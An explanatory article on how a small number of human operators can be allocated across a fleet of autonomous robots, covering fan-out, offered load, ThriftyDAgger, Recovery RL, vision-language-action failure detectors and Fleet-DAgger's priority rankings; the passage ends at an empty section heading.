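# Allocating a Small Pool of Human Operators Across a Large Fleet of Autonomous Robots

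## The problem and its basic terms

A robot fleet is a set of robots that run the same control software and do the same kind of work in parallel, each independently. Even a reliable robot eventually meets a situation it cannot handle, so businesses that run fleets also employ operators, people who help the robots remotely or on site. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose robots call on remote operators. Companies keep the number of operators small because a fleet with one operator per robot would save little labour. How to divide the operators' time is a question for robotics, the psychology of attention, and queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines).

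The same researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a laboratory version with four identical robot arms and two operators. Each arm pushes a cube across a table towards a goal. At one moment, the first and fourth arms are working without help. One operator, connected over the internet, is choosing the pushes for the second arm. The third arm's cube has hit the edge of its table, and the other operator is moving it back by hand. If the fourth arm's cube then slides into a corner that the arm cannot reach, and the first arm becomes uncertain which way to push, both arms will need help while both operators are busy.

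How long those two arms stand idle depends on three decisions. The first is when a robot should ask for help. A robot that asks too late drops things or gets stuck, and one that asks too readily takes operators away from robots that need them more. The second is the order in which operators help waiting robots. A company can leave this to the operators, set a rule (first come, first served, for instance) or use software that gives every waiting robot a priority score. *FleetAgent* (2026), a paper on remote help for driverless fleets, points out that most earlier research on remote control dealt with network delay, bandwidth and control methods, and instead examines which vehicles are likely to need an operator. The third decision is how many operators to employ, which depends on the other two because a robot that asks twice as often creates twice the work, and a good order of service can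 make a small staff tolerable.

### Requests, failures and kinds of help

A policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations into its next action, and today it is usually a trained neural network. Hoque, Chen and colleagues define a fleet strictly, as robots that all run the same policy but work independently. The robots in a swarm instead coordinate towards a common objective. This difference affects staffing because an operator can direct a swarm with one order, while the robots in a fleet run into separate problems.

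A request is a robot's call for human help. Some requests come while the robot can still move, so an operator can steer it out of difficulty. Others come after a constraint violation, a state from which the robot cannot continue alone, such as a fall, a dropped object or a car stuck off the road. A hard reset is the human work that then puts the robot back into operation, and it tends to take a lot of effort. In the block-pushing experiment, a hard reset was allotted five time steps, compared with one for a single push, and somebody had to be in the room.

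Road vehicles have their own vocabulary, set by the engineering standards body SAE. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) explains its two main terms. In remote assistance, a person supplies information, such as a suggested path or a revised goal, while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person does some or all of the driving from a distance, in real time. Remote assistance need not happen in real time, so a vehicle that has stopped safely can wait for an answer, whereas a remote driver cannot attend to anything else until the manoeuvre is over.

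### Why the robots have to do the asking

Help is human-gated when a person watches the robot and decides when to step in, and robot-gated when the robot decides when to ask for it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, compared the two with ten volunteers, each looking after three simulated robots that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. In the human-gated condition, the volunteers only watched and intervened, and the three robots together completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. With the researchers' own robot-gated method, the average rose to 9.2, even though the volunteers also played a card-matching game between requests.

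Robot-gating alone did not produce that gain. An older method, SafeDAgger, also let the robots request help, but it led to 22.1 interventions per session, against 7.9 for the new method. The robots completed only 3.0 tasks, fewer than when people simply watched them, so a bad rule for requesting help can be worse than no rule. The study was small and used simulated robots, but human monitoring already worked poorly with a fleet of only three.

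Larger robot teams are harder to supervise. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people direct two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze with an eight-minute deadline. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, and the number of robots left in the maze at the deadline jumped between four and six. Crandall and Cummings also used simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have attended to at each point, and operators chose that robot less often as the team grew. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) found a similar limit in a simulated search for disaster victims. Results improved from four robots to eight and worsened from eight to twelve, while workload rose throughout.

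Some reported numbers are much higher. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of mixed types. But measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, and the programme was about swarms.

If robots can report their own faults, the operator no longer has to look for them. Lewis, Chien and colleagues describe this arrangement as a queue in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, with the robots' requests as the jobs and the operator as the server. They tested it with 30 people who each ran six simulated search robots. Without alarms, operators had to spot a stuck robot on a map or among small camera pictures, and the delays before they selected the failed robots added up to 1,210 seconds per session. A panel that listed every fault cut this to 933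 seconds. Attending to robots sooner helps only if a shortage of robot time was limiting the work, and in this study operators found no more victims with the panel than without it. They also rated their workload about the same.

A second experiment by the same group tested whether the order in which operators handle faults affects performance. In queueing theory, taking the shortest job first provably gets the most jobs done. The researchers gave operators eight robots with faults of varying difficulty and showed them either only the quickest outstanding repair, only the oldest fault, or the full list to choose from. Neither the number of victims found nor the speed of response to faults differed among the three conditions. Lewis and colleagues suspect that people switch tasks less efficiently when a machine picks the task for them. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to treat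 an operator as an ideal server.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Long before there were fleets to staff, researchers wanted to quantify how many robots one person can run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich started from the fact that a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it, as it reaches the end of its instructions or runs into something. Neglect time is how long an unattended robot stays above a minimum acceptable performance. Interaction time is how long an operator then needs to get it working properly again.

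A simple estimate follows from these two quantities. Over one full cycle the robot takes up the operator for the interaction time and leaves the operator free for the neglect time. The share of the operator's time that it demands is therefore

interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

If each robot demands a tenth of a person, one person can run ten. The number of robots, which Olsen and Goodrich call the fan-out, is one divided by that share:

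fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time.

If each robot needs one minute of help and then runs for nine, one operator can handle ten robots, a fan-out of ten. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine are running, and the operator gets back to each just as its nine minutes end. This estimate assumes that every robot needs help exactly on schedule and that switching between robots takes no time.

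Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot works effectively after a command before it stops making progress or receives another command. They had first tried to measure neglect time by setting robots down at random and timing them, but the results were too long because real users stepped in earlier, either when they saw a dead end coming or when they did not trust the robot to sort out a small problem. Their revised definition of fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. A car moves while the driver steers but can hardly be left alone, so its activity time barely exceeds its interaction time and one person drives one car. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so its fan-out is very large.

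Olsen and Wood tested the equation in races for cash prizes, in which each player had 18 simulated robots to search a maze. In a cluttered maze, measured fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at obstacles and 5.11 for robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles. The path-planning robots reached 9.09 in a more open maze. Better autonomy and easier surroundings both raise fan-out, but slowing the robots down raised it too, because a slow robot takes longer to hit something. Fan-out measures how many robots an operator can attend to, so a company that pursued it for its own sake could end up with many robots that each do little work.

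Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts: checking the robots and picking one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Robot-gated requests remove much of the first part but leave the other three. *Fleet-DAgger* assumes that operators understand every situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay, and lists this assumption among the limits of its model. The effort per robot also depends on the interface. It rose by 25% to 46% when Olsen and Wood gave players a lower-resolution display that forced them to scroll. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of people who monitor robots remotely, reports that poorly designed interfaces lead to high workload and misdirected attention.

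As a forecast, the simple formula did badly in Crandall and Cummings's maze. The best team size there was between four and six. The formula's answer climbed almost in a straight line with the number of robots in the session that supplied the measurements. People with only two robots kept adjusting their routes, which cut the neglect times short and made the robots look needier than they were. A later version adds the time robots spend waiting for the operator:

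fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time).

This gave steadier answers, but they were all too low. None of the four methods tested consistently predicted the team size that worked best.

### Offered load and utilisation

A company with many robots and several operators can measure the operators' workload by counting the robots' requests for help. Offered load is the request rate multiplied by the average handling time, and it equals the average number of busy operators. If a fleet sends 30 requests an hour and each takes four minutes, the offered load is 120 operator-minutes per hour, or two operators. Utilisation is the offered load divided by the number of operators on duty, so with three operators it is 67%.

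A robot's offered load is the share of an operator's attention it takes up, so the fan-out is the fleet size at which one operator reaches 100% utilisation. This makes fan-out a poor staffing target, because an operator with no slack cannot catch up after two robots happen to fail together, and later requests are delayed too.

A recent calculation starts from real robot arms. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, train an arm on a hard task, such as fitting a disk over a rod, with the help of its easy reverse, taking the disk off. The arm alternates between the two, so that each attempt sets the scene for the next. When the automatic reset fails, the arm returns to its home position and an operator restores the scene, which is a hard reset. The researchers recorded how long the arm ran on each of four tasks and how much recovery work it needed, then multiplied by ten:

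| Task | Robot running time | Operator's recovery time | Utilisation of one operator with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% |

The formula is the number of robots times recovery time divided by running time. Nobody ran ten robots, so the estimate assumes that all ten work at once and that each behaves like the one tested. It also leaves out the time people spent recording demonstrations beforehand, 50 per task at about 20 seconds each, though a fleet with a shared policy would need those only once. Even so, judging by these figures, one person could look after ten such arms and still have most of the day free.

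Qiao and colleagues add that these averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times. In the test-tube task, each robot needs an operator about 3% of the time. If ten such robots failed independently, two or more would need help at once for roughly 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That is tolerable when the worst outcome is an idle arm. But independence is doubtful because robots in a fleet share a policy. A change of lighting or a new kind of test tube that causes one to fail may cause all ten to fail within minutes, while barely changing the average load over a month. Qiao and colleagues propose staggering the robots' working and training periods and pausing only the robot that is waiting, but they have not measured how much either step would help.

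## How a robot estimates its progress and its danger: ThriftyDAgger and Recovery RL

To ask for help in time, a robot needs to predict how its work will go if nobody steps in. In a fleet, the two most important predictions are the progress estimate, which is the estimated probability that the robot will complete its task, and the violation probability, which is the estimated probability that it will violate a constraint. Both estimates come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the outcomes of its actions. In that field, a critic is a neural network that takes the robot's current state and proposed action and predicts what will follow under the current policy.

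### Two critics with the same equation

For the progress estimate, Hoque and colleagues trained a goal critic as part of *ThriftyDAgger*. Let g(s) be 1 if the robot has reached its goal in state s, and 0 otherwise. The critic's value G for state s and action a should then satisfy

G(s, a) = g(s) + (1 − g(s)) × γ × G(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the robot's policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. At the goal the value is 1. Anywhere else it is the value one step later, slightly reduced. Nobody has to label the states in between. Training adjusts the network until its output at each recorded step matches the right-hand side, so information about the outcome spreads backwards from the end of an attempt.

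Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic of the same form. Here c(s) is 1 in a constraint violation and 0 otherwise, and E stands for the average over the possible next steps:

V(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ × E[V(s′, a′)].

Recovery RL uses two policies and no operator. One policy pursues the task, and the other takes over and steers the robot back towards safety whenever V for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the same signal could call a person instead when the recovery policy is too hard to learn.

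The discount factor decides whether these values can pass for probabilities. Suppose a robot arm is three steps from the end of its task. The first two steps always go well. On the last, the arm places a cup on a shelf with probability 0.8 and drops it with probability 0.2. The calculation starts at the end, where a placed cup has G = 1 and V = 0 and a dropped cup has G = 0 and V = 1. One step earlier, G is γ × 0.8 and V is γ × 0.2. Each further step back multiplies both by γ again:

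| Steps before the end | G, γ = 0.9999 | V, γ = 1 | V, γ = 0.85 | V, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7999 | 0.2 | 0.170 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.7998 | 0.2 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.7998 | 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.025 |

With γ = 1, V is exactly the probability that the robot will ever reach a violation. ThriftyDAgger's goal critic uses γ = 0.9999, which discounts its output by less than 2% over a 175-step attempt, so the output is close to a true probability. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose much lower values for the safety critic, from 0.5 to 0.85, because high values spread the estimated danger over so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

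A discounted violation probability therefore combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. In one simulated maze, Recovery RL used a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15. A collision that is certain to happen has a value of 0.125 when it is three steps away and 0.25 when it is two steps away, so the recovery policy takes over two steps before the collision. That may be enough for software that reacts at once, but an operator who needs half a minute to connect would be too late.

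### ThriftyDAgger step by step

ThriftyDAgger is one of a family of methods in which a robot learns by imitating people, who correct it while it works. In the main simulated task, threading a ring over a peg, it starts from 30 human demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues train five policy networks, each on a different random sample of this data. At every time step the robot makes two checks.

The first check is for uncertainty, which ThriftyDAgger calls novelty and measures as the variance of the five networks' proposed actions, averaged over their components (movement, rotation, grip). If the proposals are similar, the state probably resembles the demonstrations, but if they vary widely, the robot has no relevant demonstration to imitate. The second check is for risk, defined as 1 minus the progress estimate. It catches states that are familiar but difficult, such as when the ring has to fit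 over the peg. The robot requests help if either number exceeds its threshold.

In earlier methods, people tuned these thresholds by hand. With ThriftyDAgger, they instead set a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help. If the budget is 1%, ThriftyDAgger sets each threshold at the value that only 1% of previously visited states exceeded, and it recalculates both thresholds after every attempt. In the ring task, novelty triggered a switch to human control at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The total was nearly twice the nominal budget because the budget applies to each check separately.

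The budget also sets only how often the robot calls the operator, not how long each intervention lasts. ThriftyDAgger's interventions were long. During training, operators performed about 44 actions per successful attempt, compared with 20 for the older SafeDAgger.

Control returns to the robot when the action it would have taken is close to the operator's and its risk has fallen below the median of previously visited states. This threshold is lower than the one for requesting help, which the robot does when its risk is among the highest 1% it has encountered. After each attempt, the policy learns from the operator's corrections and the critic learns from all the data.

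After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed the ring task without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person chose when to intervene during training and 24 with SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty check or the risk check cut the result to 49. With an operator on call, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts. The method was also tested on a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs using only camera images, which succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and all 15 with help. On a harder simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 56 when a person chose when to intervene, so its timing was not always better than a person's.

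In the user study with three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger nearly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with human monitoring. Robots that needed help waited in a first-come, first-served queue. Between requests, volunteers matched 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger, whose robots they felt kept asking for help in very similar situations. The average robot was idle for 26 of the 350 time steps with ThriftyDAgger and 38 with SafeDAgger.

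Even with the better method, the operator was steering a robot for 179 of the 350 steps, or 51% of the time, with only three robots. Each robot took about 17% of the operator's time, and at that rate six robots would take up all of it. The study therefore does not show that one person could run a large fleet of these robots.

### Hysteresis: what LazyDAgger added

ThriftyDAgger took its strict rule for handing back control from an earlier method by the same group. SafeDAgger, by contrast, uses a classifier that predicts whether the robot's action would differ from a person's by more than a set threshold. The person takes over when the classifier predicts that it would, and the robot resumes as soon as the classifier predicts that it wouldn't. Near the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps.

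*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much operator time goes to switching control between robot and human. Let L be the time one switch takes, measured in robot actions. An operator who takes over ten times for two actions each spends 20L + 20, because every visit starts and ends with a switch. Two visits of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40 for the same 20 actions of help.

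LazyDAgger changed the switching rule by setting a lower threshold for returning control than for requesting help, a gap engineers call hysteresis. It also stopped relying on the classifier during interventions, when the program can compare the operator's action directly with the robot's proposal. It added small random disturbances to the operator's actions, which gave the policy a wider range of situations to learn from.

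Switches fell by 79%, 56% and 46% on three simulated walking and running tasks. In ten trials on a physical robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a cloth, LazyDAgger made 21 switches and completed eight trials, while SafeDAgger made 53 and completed two. The operator performed more actions with LazyDAgger, 43 against 34. Whether fewer, longer visits save time overall depends on L. On one of the simulated tasks, LazyDAgger saved time overall only when a switch took longer than 7.6 actions. Both of its failed cloth trials happened because the robot didn't request help, which no rule about handing back control can fix.

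### Why one estimate is not enough

In the cup example, the arm either succeeds or drops the cup, so without discounting the two estimates add up to 1 and one would be enough. Real robots can also get stuck and do neither. If a ring is wedged against the side of the peg, the progress estimate is low because the robot will probably never finish, but if nothing can fall or break, the violation probability is also low. The robot can then wait, losing only the time it sits idle.

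A robot can also be in danger when it is close to success. In one Recovery RL task, a gripper has to pull a red block out of a group without toppling any of the others. To collect examples of toppling, Thananjeyan and colleagues guided the gripper towards the red block and added random errors to its movements once it was near. The robot is in most danger just before it succeeds. Its progress estimate could match that of a robot carrying a block across an empty table, but only the robot reaching into the group is likely to need a hard reset. Fleet-DAgger later used both kinds of estimate, together with uncertainty, to rank the robots in a fleet.

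### How the estimates go wrong

A critic can learn about violations only from examples, and a reasonably careful robot produces few. For the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately provoked violations, but only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps they supplied contained one. Performance held up with as few as 1,000 recorded steps and dropped sharply below that.

In the block task, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95% of violations, meaning that the critic had flagged the danger but the robot failed to escape. On a physical surgical robot avoiding obstacles, the recovery policy was active in none of the violations. Violations made up 649 of the 6,000 steps in that critic's initial training data, so their rarity is not the only problem. The researchers blame the quality of the critic, which had to estimate the arm's distance from obstacles using small overhead camera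 images. The test covered only one task and three runs, but it suggests a risk for camera-driven fleets, where a robot that fails to request help looks just like one that needs none.

The risk estimate can also be wrong in unfamiliar states. A neural network returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and may give no sign that the number is wrong. ThriftyDAgger therefore uses the risk estimate only in states that pass the novelty check. When Hoque and colleagues removed that check in the block-stacking task, successes without help fell from 52 to 8 out of 100.

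A critic that separates safe from unsafe states may still be poorly calibrated. In a calibrated critic, scores match frequencies, so a violation should follow about 20% of the states scored 0.2. Recovery RL deliberately gives up calibration for caution by training two copies of the safety critic and using the higher value, which exaggerates the danger. The discount factor, by contrast, lowers the estimate.

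### From one robot's threshold to a fleet's ranking

Hoque and colleagues argue that their critic only needs to be accurate enough to separate risky states from the rest. This is true for a single robot. If its critic doubles every probability, a threshold based on the robot's own past scores also doubles, so the robot requests help at the same moments. Doubling the scores of every robot in a fleet would also do no harm, since the robots would be ranked in the same order.

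Ranking robots by score can put them in the wrong order when the critic's error differs between robots. Suppose a critic doubles the true violation probability for robots that handle cups and halves it for robots that handle boxes. A cup robot with a true probability of 0.2 then scores 0.4, while a box robot with a true probability of 0.6 scores 0.3. With a separate threshold for each kind of robot, both can still ask for help when they should. But a ranking by score puts the cup robot first, although the box robot is three times as likely to drop something. The error can differ even between robots that share a policy and a critic, because lighting, objects and camera angles vary between stations.

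Ranking is also a harder test because it compares robots that have already crossed the threshold. A critic can be excellent at telling danger from safety and still be poor at distinguishing which of two robots in danger is worse off. If a priority score adds a progress estimate to a violation probability, exaggerating either one changes their relative weight. A company that wants to rank robots should therefore check calibration separately for each task and site, because a single overall accuracy figure would not reveal where the estimates are miscalibrated.

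### Failure detectors for vision-language-action models

Each critic described above was trained for one task. Many newer robots run vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can attempt tasks they were not trained on. Training a critic for every possible instruction is impractical, so researchers have looked for signs of failure that apply across tasks.

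*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, Sentinel, which uses one monitor for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress. The robots it monitors plan a short series of actions, carry out the first few and plan again, so successive plans overlap. The first monitor measures how much the overlapping parts disagree. The second uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to judge whether the robot is steadily doing something that will not complete the task. The paper warns that these two categories might not cover every failure and that the method has no formal guarantee of detection. Agia's later thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), stresses that the monitors need no examples of failure, which avoids the shortage of such examples that limited the safety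 critic.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) predicts failure from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. When the model was failing, this activity tended to lie in the same region whatever the task. *SAFE* trains a small network to turn the activity into one failure score, using successful and failed attempts labelled only by their final outcome. Computing the score adds less than a millisecond, whereas methods that compare ten sampled actions slowed the robot's model by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

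The main measure in SAFE suits the ranking problem because it is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with 50% equivalent to guessing. On tasks absent from training, SAFE averaged 78% across the simulated tests, compared with 74% for the best earlier method. SAFE therefore still ranked more than one pair in five in the wrong order, even though the comparison used each attempt's highest score over its whole length. Software that ranks a live fleet has to compare attempts that are still under way.

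SAFE sets its alarm threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that works from a set of successful attempts. For each moment of an attempt, the method sets a limit so that only a chosen share of successful attempts, say 5%, should ever cross it. This guarantee covers false alarms, not missed failures, and it holds only if new attempts resemble the ones used to set the limit. In a fleet that completes 600 successful attempts an hour, a 5% rate allows 30 needless requests an hour.

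One version of SAFE produces a score that can trigger alarms for a single robot but is unsuitable for ranking a fleet. It adds up its output at every step, so the score tends to grow with time. The alarm threshold also changes over time, which solves the problem for a single robot, but sorting a fleet by the raw score would favour robots that have been at their task longest. The single score also doesn't show why an alarm was raised. In tests on a real arm, it crossed the threshold in one attempt because the robot had frozen and in another because an object had slipped from its gripper. Separate estimates of progress and violation would distinguish these two cases.

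Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, criticise SAFE for labelling every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including a good grasp made long before the robot dropped the object. They instead train their detector to give failed attempts a higher maximum score than successful ones, and to give higher scores after a failure begins than before. This improved accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best earlier classifier. The method trains the detector to rank failed attempts above successful ones, which is necessary for ranking robots, but does not directly train it to rank two failing robots against each other.

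### Judging success from video

A more general approach is to show a vision-language model a recording and ask whether the robot did its job. In principle, one model could assess every robot in a mixed fleet. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes recognised. Newer models may do better.

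The average combines very different results for different kinds of task. The models' judgements were most reliable when an object's visible movement showed whether the robot had succeeded. On assembly work, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact, no model scored above 0.60. The models also tended to answer that the robot had succeeded when the evidence was unclear. In a fleet, a robot wrongly judged successful does not request help and moves on, leaving a peg half inserted, for example.

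Training a model specifically to detect failures helped less than its developers had hoped. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, built a dataset of more than 36,000 examples, many of them failures created by altering successful attempts, because recordings of real failures are scarce. Their model judged 77% to 86% of executed actions correctly on three real-world tests. In FailBench, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.63. It scored 0.85 on altered recordings from a collection it had trained on, but 0.50 on a set of real bin-picking attempts. A company would learn little from a detector's published accuracy unless it also tested the detector on its own robots.

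Navasardyan and colleagues note that detectors that read a robot's internal signals also lose accuracy when the scene is cluttered, the lighting or objects change, or somebody rewords the instruction. Letting video judges reason for longer did not remove their bias towards success. Cropping the picture to the area that determines the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points, but scores for contact-heavy assembly stayed below 0.60. Four of the 14 sources had also recorded force or sound, which the test did not use. A force reading may show that a peg is only half inserted when the camera cannot.

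## Fleet-DAgger: ranking 100 simulated robots for 10 operators

When several robots need help at once, the system has to rank them using the estimates of uncertainty, progress and danger. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues proposed Fleet-DAgger, a family of algorithms for doing this, along with a mathematical statement of the problem and free software to simulate it. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the practice of adding a person's corrections to a robot's training data while the robot works. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), robotics companies had until then relied on ad hoc methods to decide when a robot should hand over control.

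### The allocation problem

A fleet has N robots and M operators, with M much smaller than N, and time passes in equal steps. At every step an allocation policy fills in a table with a row for each robot and a column for each operator. It puts a 1 where an operator is to help a robot and a 0 everywhere else. No row or column may contain more than one 1, because each operator helps one robot at a time and each robot gets one operator. In the block-pushing experiment, when one operator is steering the second arm and the other is resetting the third, the table is:

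| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Arm 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Arm 4 | 0 | 0 |

The allocation policy can use every robot's state, the robots' current control policy, the previous table and how long each visit has lasted. If a robot has violated a constraint, its operator carries out a hard reset, which takes a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the operator steers the robot, one action per step. Only the steering actions go into a shared set of training data, from which the fleet's control policy learns during the run. The choice of which robot to help therefore affects both how soon that robot gets moving and how well every robot will work later. Most earlier research on sharing operators treated the robots' policy as fixed.

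### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation policy by its return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total operator time).

The total reward covers all robots and all steps, and in the experiments each completed task earned a reward of 1. The total operator time is the number of 1s in all the tables of a run, and the experiments measured this time in hundreds of steps. The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps.

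Apart from that added 1, the formula equals the average reward per robot divided by the average time each operator spends helping, so dividing the same help among more operators raises the return. If 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks with 20,000 steps of help from ten operators, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 201, or about 0.5. If twenty operators share the same 20,000 steps, the return doubles to about 1, although the fleet produces no more and the company pays twice the wages. The measure can compare two ways of ranking robots for a given staff, but it is unsuitable for deciding how many operators to employ.

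The return has no explicit penalty for waiting either, so an idle robot lowers it only by completing fewer tasks. Two methods that complete the same number of tasks with the same amount of help get the same return, even if one spreads short waits across the fleet and the other leaves a single robot idle all day. Hoque and colleagues report idle time and hard resets separately, and mention that a fleet in a dangerous setting might aim to minimise constraint violations instead.

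### What happens in one time step

The user of Fleet-DAgger supplies a priority function, which gives each robot a score of zero or more, and a minimum length for each intervention. At every step, the software scores all the robots. Operators doing a hard reset stay with their robot until the reset is finished, and operators who are steering stay until the minimum time has passed. The software then sorts the remaining robots by score and sends the free operators to the highest-scoring ones. An operator whose minimum time is up can continue with the same robot if it still ranks high enough, but otherwise must leave it.

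A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if operators are idle. This rule means the demand for help can fall as the robots learn. Otherwise, all ten operators would be busy for the whole run, because some robots always rank highest.

Like the hysteresis in LazyDAgger, the minimum time stops control from switching rapidly back and forth between robot and operator. In the simulations it was five steps. When Hoque and colleagues cut it to one, operators handed back control too early and the return fell. The return also fell at 20 steps and above, because operators stayed longer than necessary. Very long interventions kept operators away from robots that had violated a constraint. These interventions may also teach the policy less, since they mostly record situations a skilled operator gets into rather than the robot's own mistakes.

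The published pseudocode departs from the description in one detail by assigning free operators in numerical order, so a robot that still needs help can get a different operator halfway through a task. The model does not penalize this, because all its operators are identical and switch instantly. In practice, a new operator would first have to work out what the robot was doing.

### Two rankings of the same five robots

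The researchers prefer a priority function called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk, where risk is the probability of violating a constraint. It ranks robots that have already violated a constraint first, then robots whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, from most to least uncertain, and then robots whose risk exceeds a separate threshold. They reason that a fallen robot achieves nothing until somebody resets it, an uncertain robot has no example to imitate, and steering an endangered robot to safety takes an operator less effort than a hard reset.

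At the beginning of a run, C.U.R. instead gives fallen robots a score of zero. The untrained policy would soon make them fall again, so the operators concentrate on steering fewer robots, which produces training data. This phase lasted 250 to 2,500 of the 10,000 steps, depending on the task.

Fleet-ThriftyDAgger ranks robots by combining ThriftyDAgger's two measures, uncertainty and the probability of failure (1 minus the progress estimate). Because these are on different scales, the software standardises each one, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (both running estimates), then takes a weighted sum. Robots whose sum exceeds a threshold come first, in order of the sum, followed by robots that have violated a constraint.

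An invented example with two operators shows how much the two methods can differ. C.U.R. uses thresholds of 0.05 for uncertainty and 0.5 for violation probability, as in two of the three simulated tasks. The sum gives both quantities equal weight, uses the averages of the four robots still running, and has a threshold of 0.

| Robot | Uncertainty | Violation probability | Progress estimate | Place under C.U.R. | Standardised sum | Place under Fleet-ThriftyDAgger |
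|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | constraint violated | – | – | 1 | – | 4 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.07 | 3 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | −0.76 | no help |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | no help | 0.40 | 1 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.28 | 2 |

C.U.R. sends the operators to A and B. It sends no one to D while D's numbers stay the same, even if fifty operators are free. D is stuck, like the ring wedged against its peg, but it is safe and its policy is confident, so neither estimate reveals the problem.

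Fleet-ThriftyDAgger sends the operators to D and E. D's uncertainty is 1.06 standard deviations below average, but its probability of failure is 1.46 above, so the two sum to 0.40. B's two values, 1.43 above and 1.36 below, almost cancel. This method has weaknesses too. A cannot do anything until somebody resets it, but it ranks below three robots that are still moving. C is more likely than not to violate a constraint, but it gets no help because its uncertainty is low and its probability of failure is about average.

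Both rankings depend heavily on settings people have to choose. If the uncertainty threshold were 0.15, as in the third simulated task, B and E would drop out of the C.U.R. ranking and the second operator would go to C. Doubling the weight of uncertainty in the sum would put B first with 1.50 and E second with 0.72, and D would fall below the threshold.

### No published score combines progress and danger

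C.U.R. doesn't estimate progress, and Fleet-ThriftyDAgger doesn't estimate the probability of a violation. No published rule appears to combine the two in one priority score, and the closest work addresses other problems. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a learned policy that weighs whether the robot can make progress alone against how much help would achieve, but it decides when a robot should ask for help, not which robot an operator should help first. *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which robot arms share operators, detects failures automatically and then serves the earliest request. A scoring function learned from an operator's own choices could in principle weigh progress and danger together. Hoque and colleagues cite an earlier project of this kind, in which software learned how to guide a person through a fleet of twelve robots from the way that person handled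 four.

A joint score would separate robots that the existing rules don't distinguish. Suppose the estimates in the example are true probabilities and every attempt ends in success, a constraint violation or the robot getting stuck. D then has an 88% chance of getting stuck, and C has none. To rank them, for instance by the value gained per minute of operator time, a company would have to estimate the loss from a stuck robot and the loss from a fallen one.

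The missing progress estimate did little harm in the simulated walking tasks because every attempt had a time limit, after which the robot restarted without an operator. A warehouse arm jammed against the side of a bin may have no such limit. A crude fix for a company using C.U.R. would be to treat any attempt that runs too long as a constraint violation.

### The simulations

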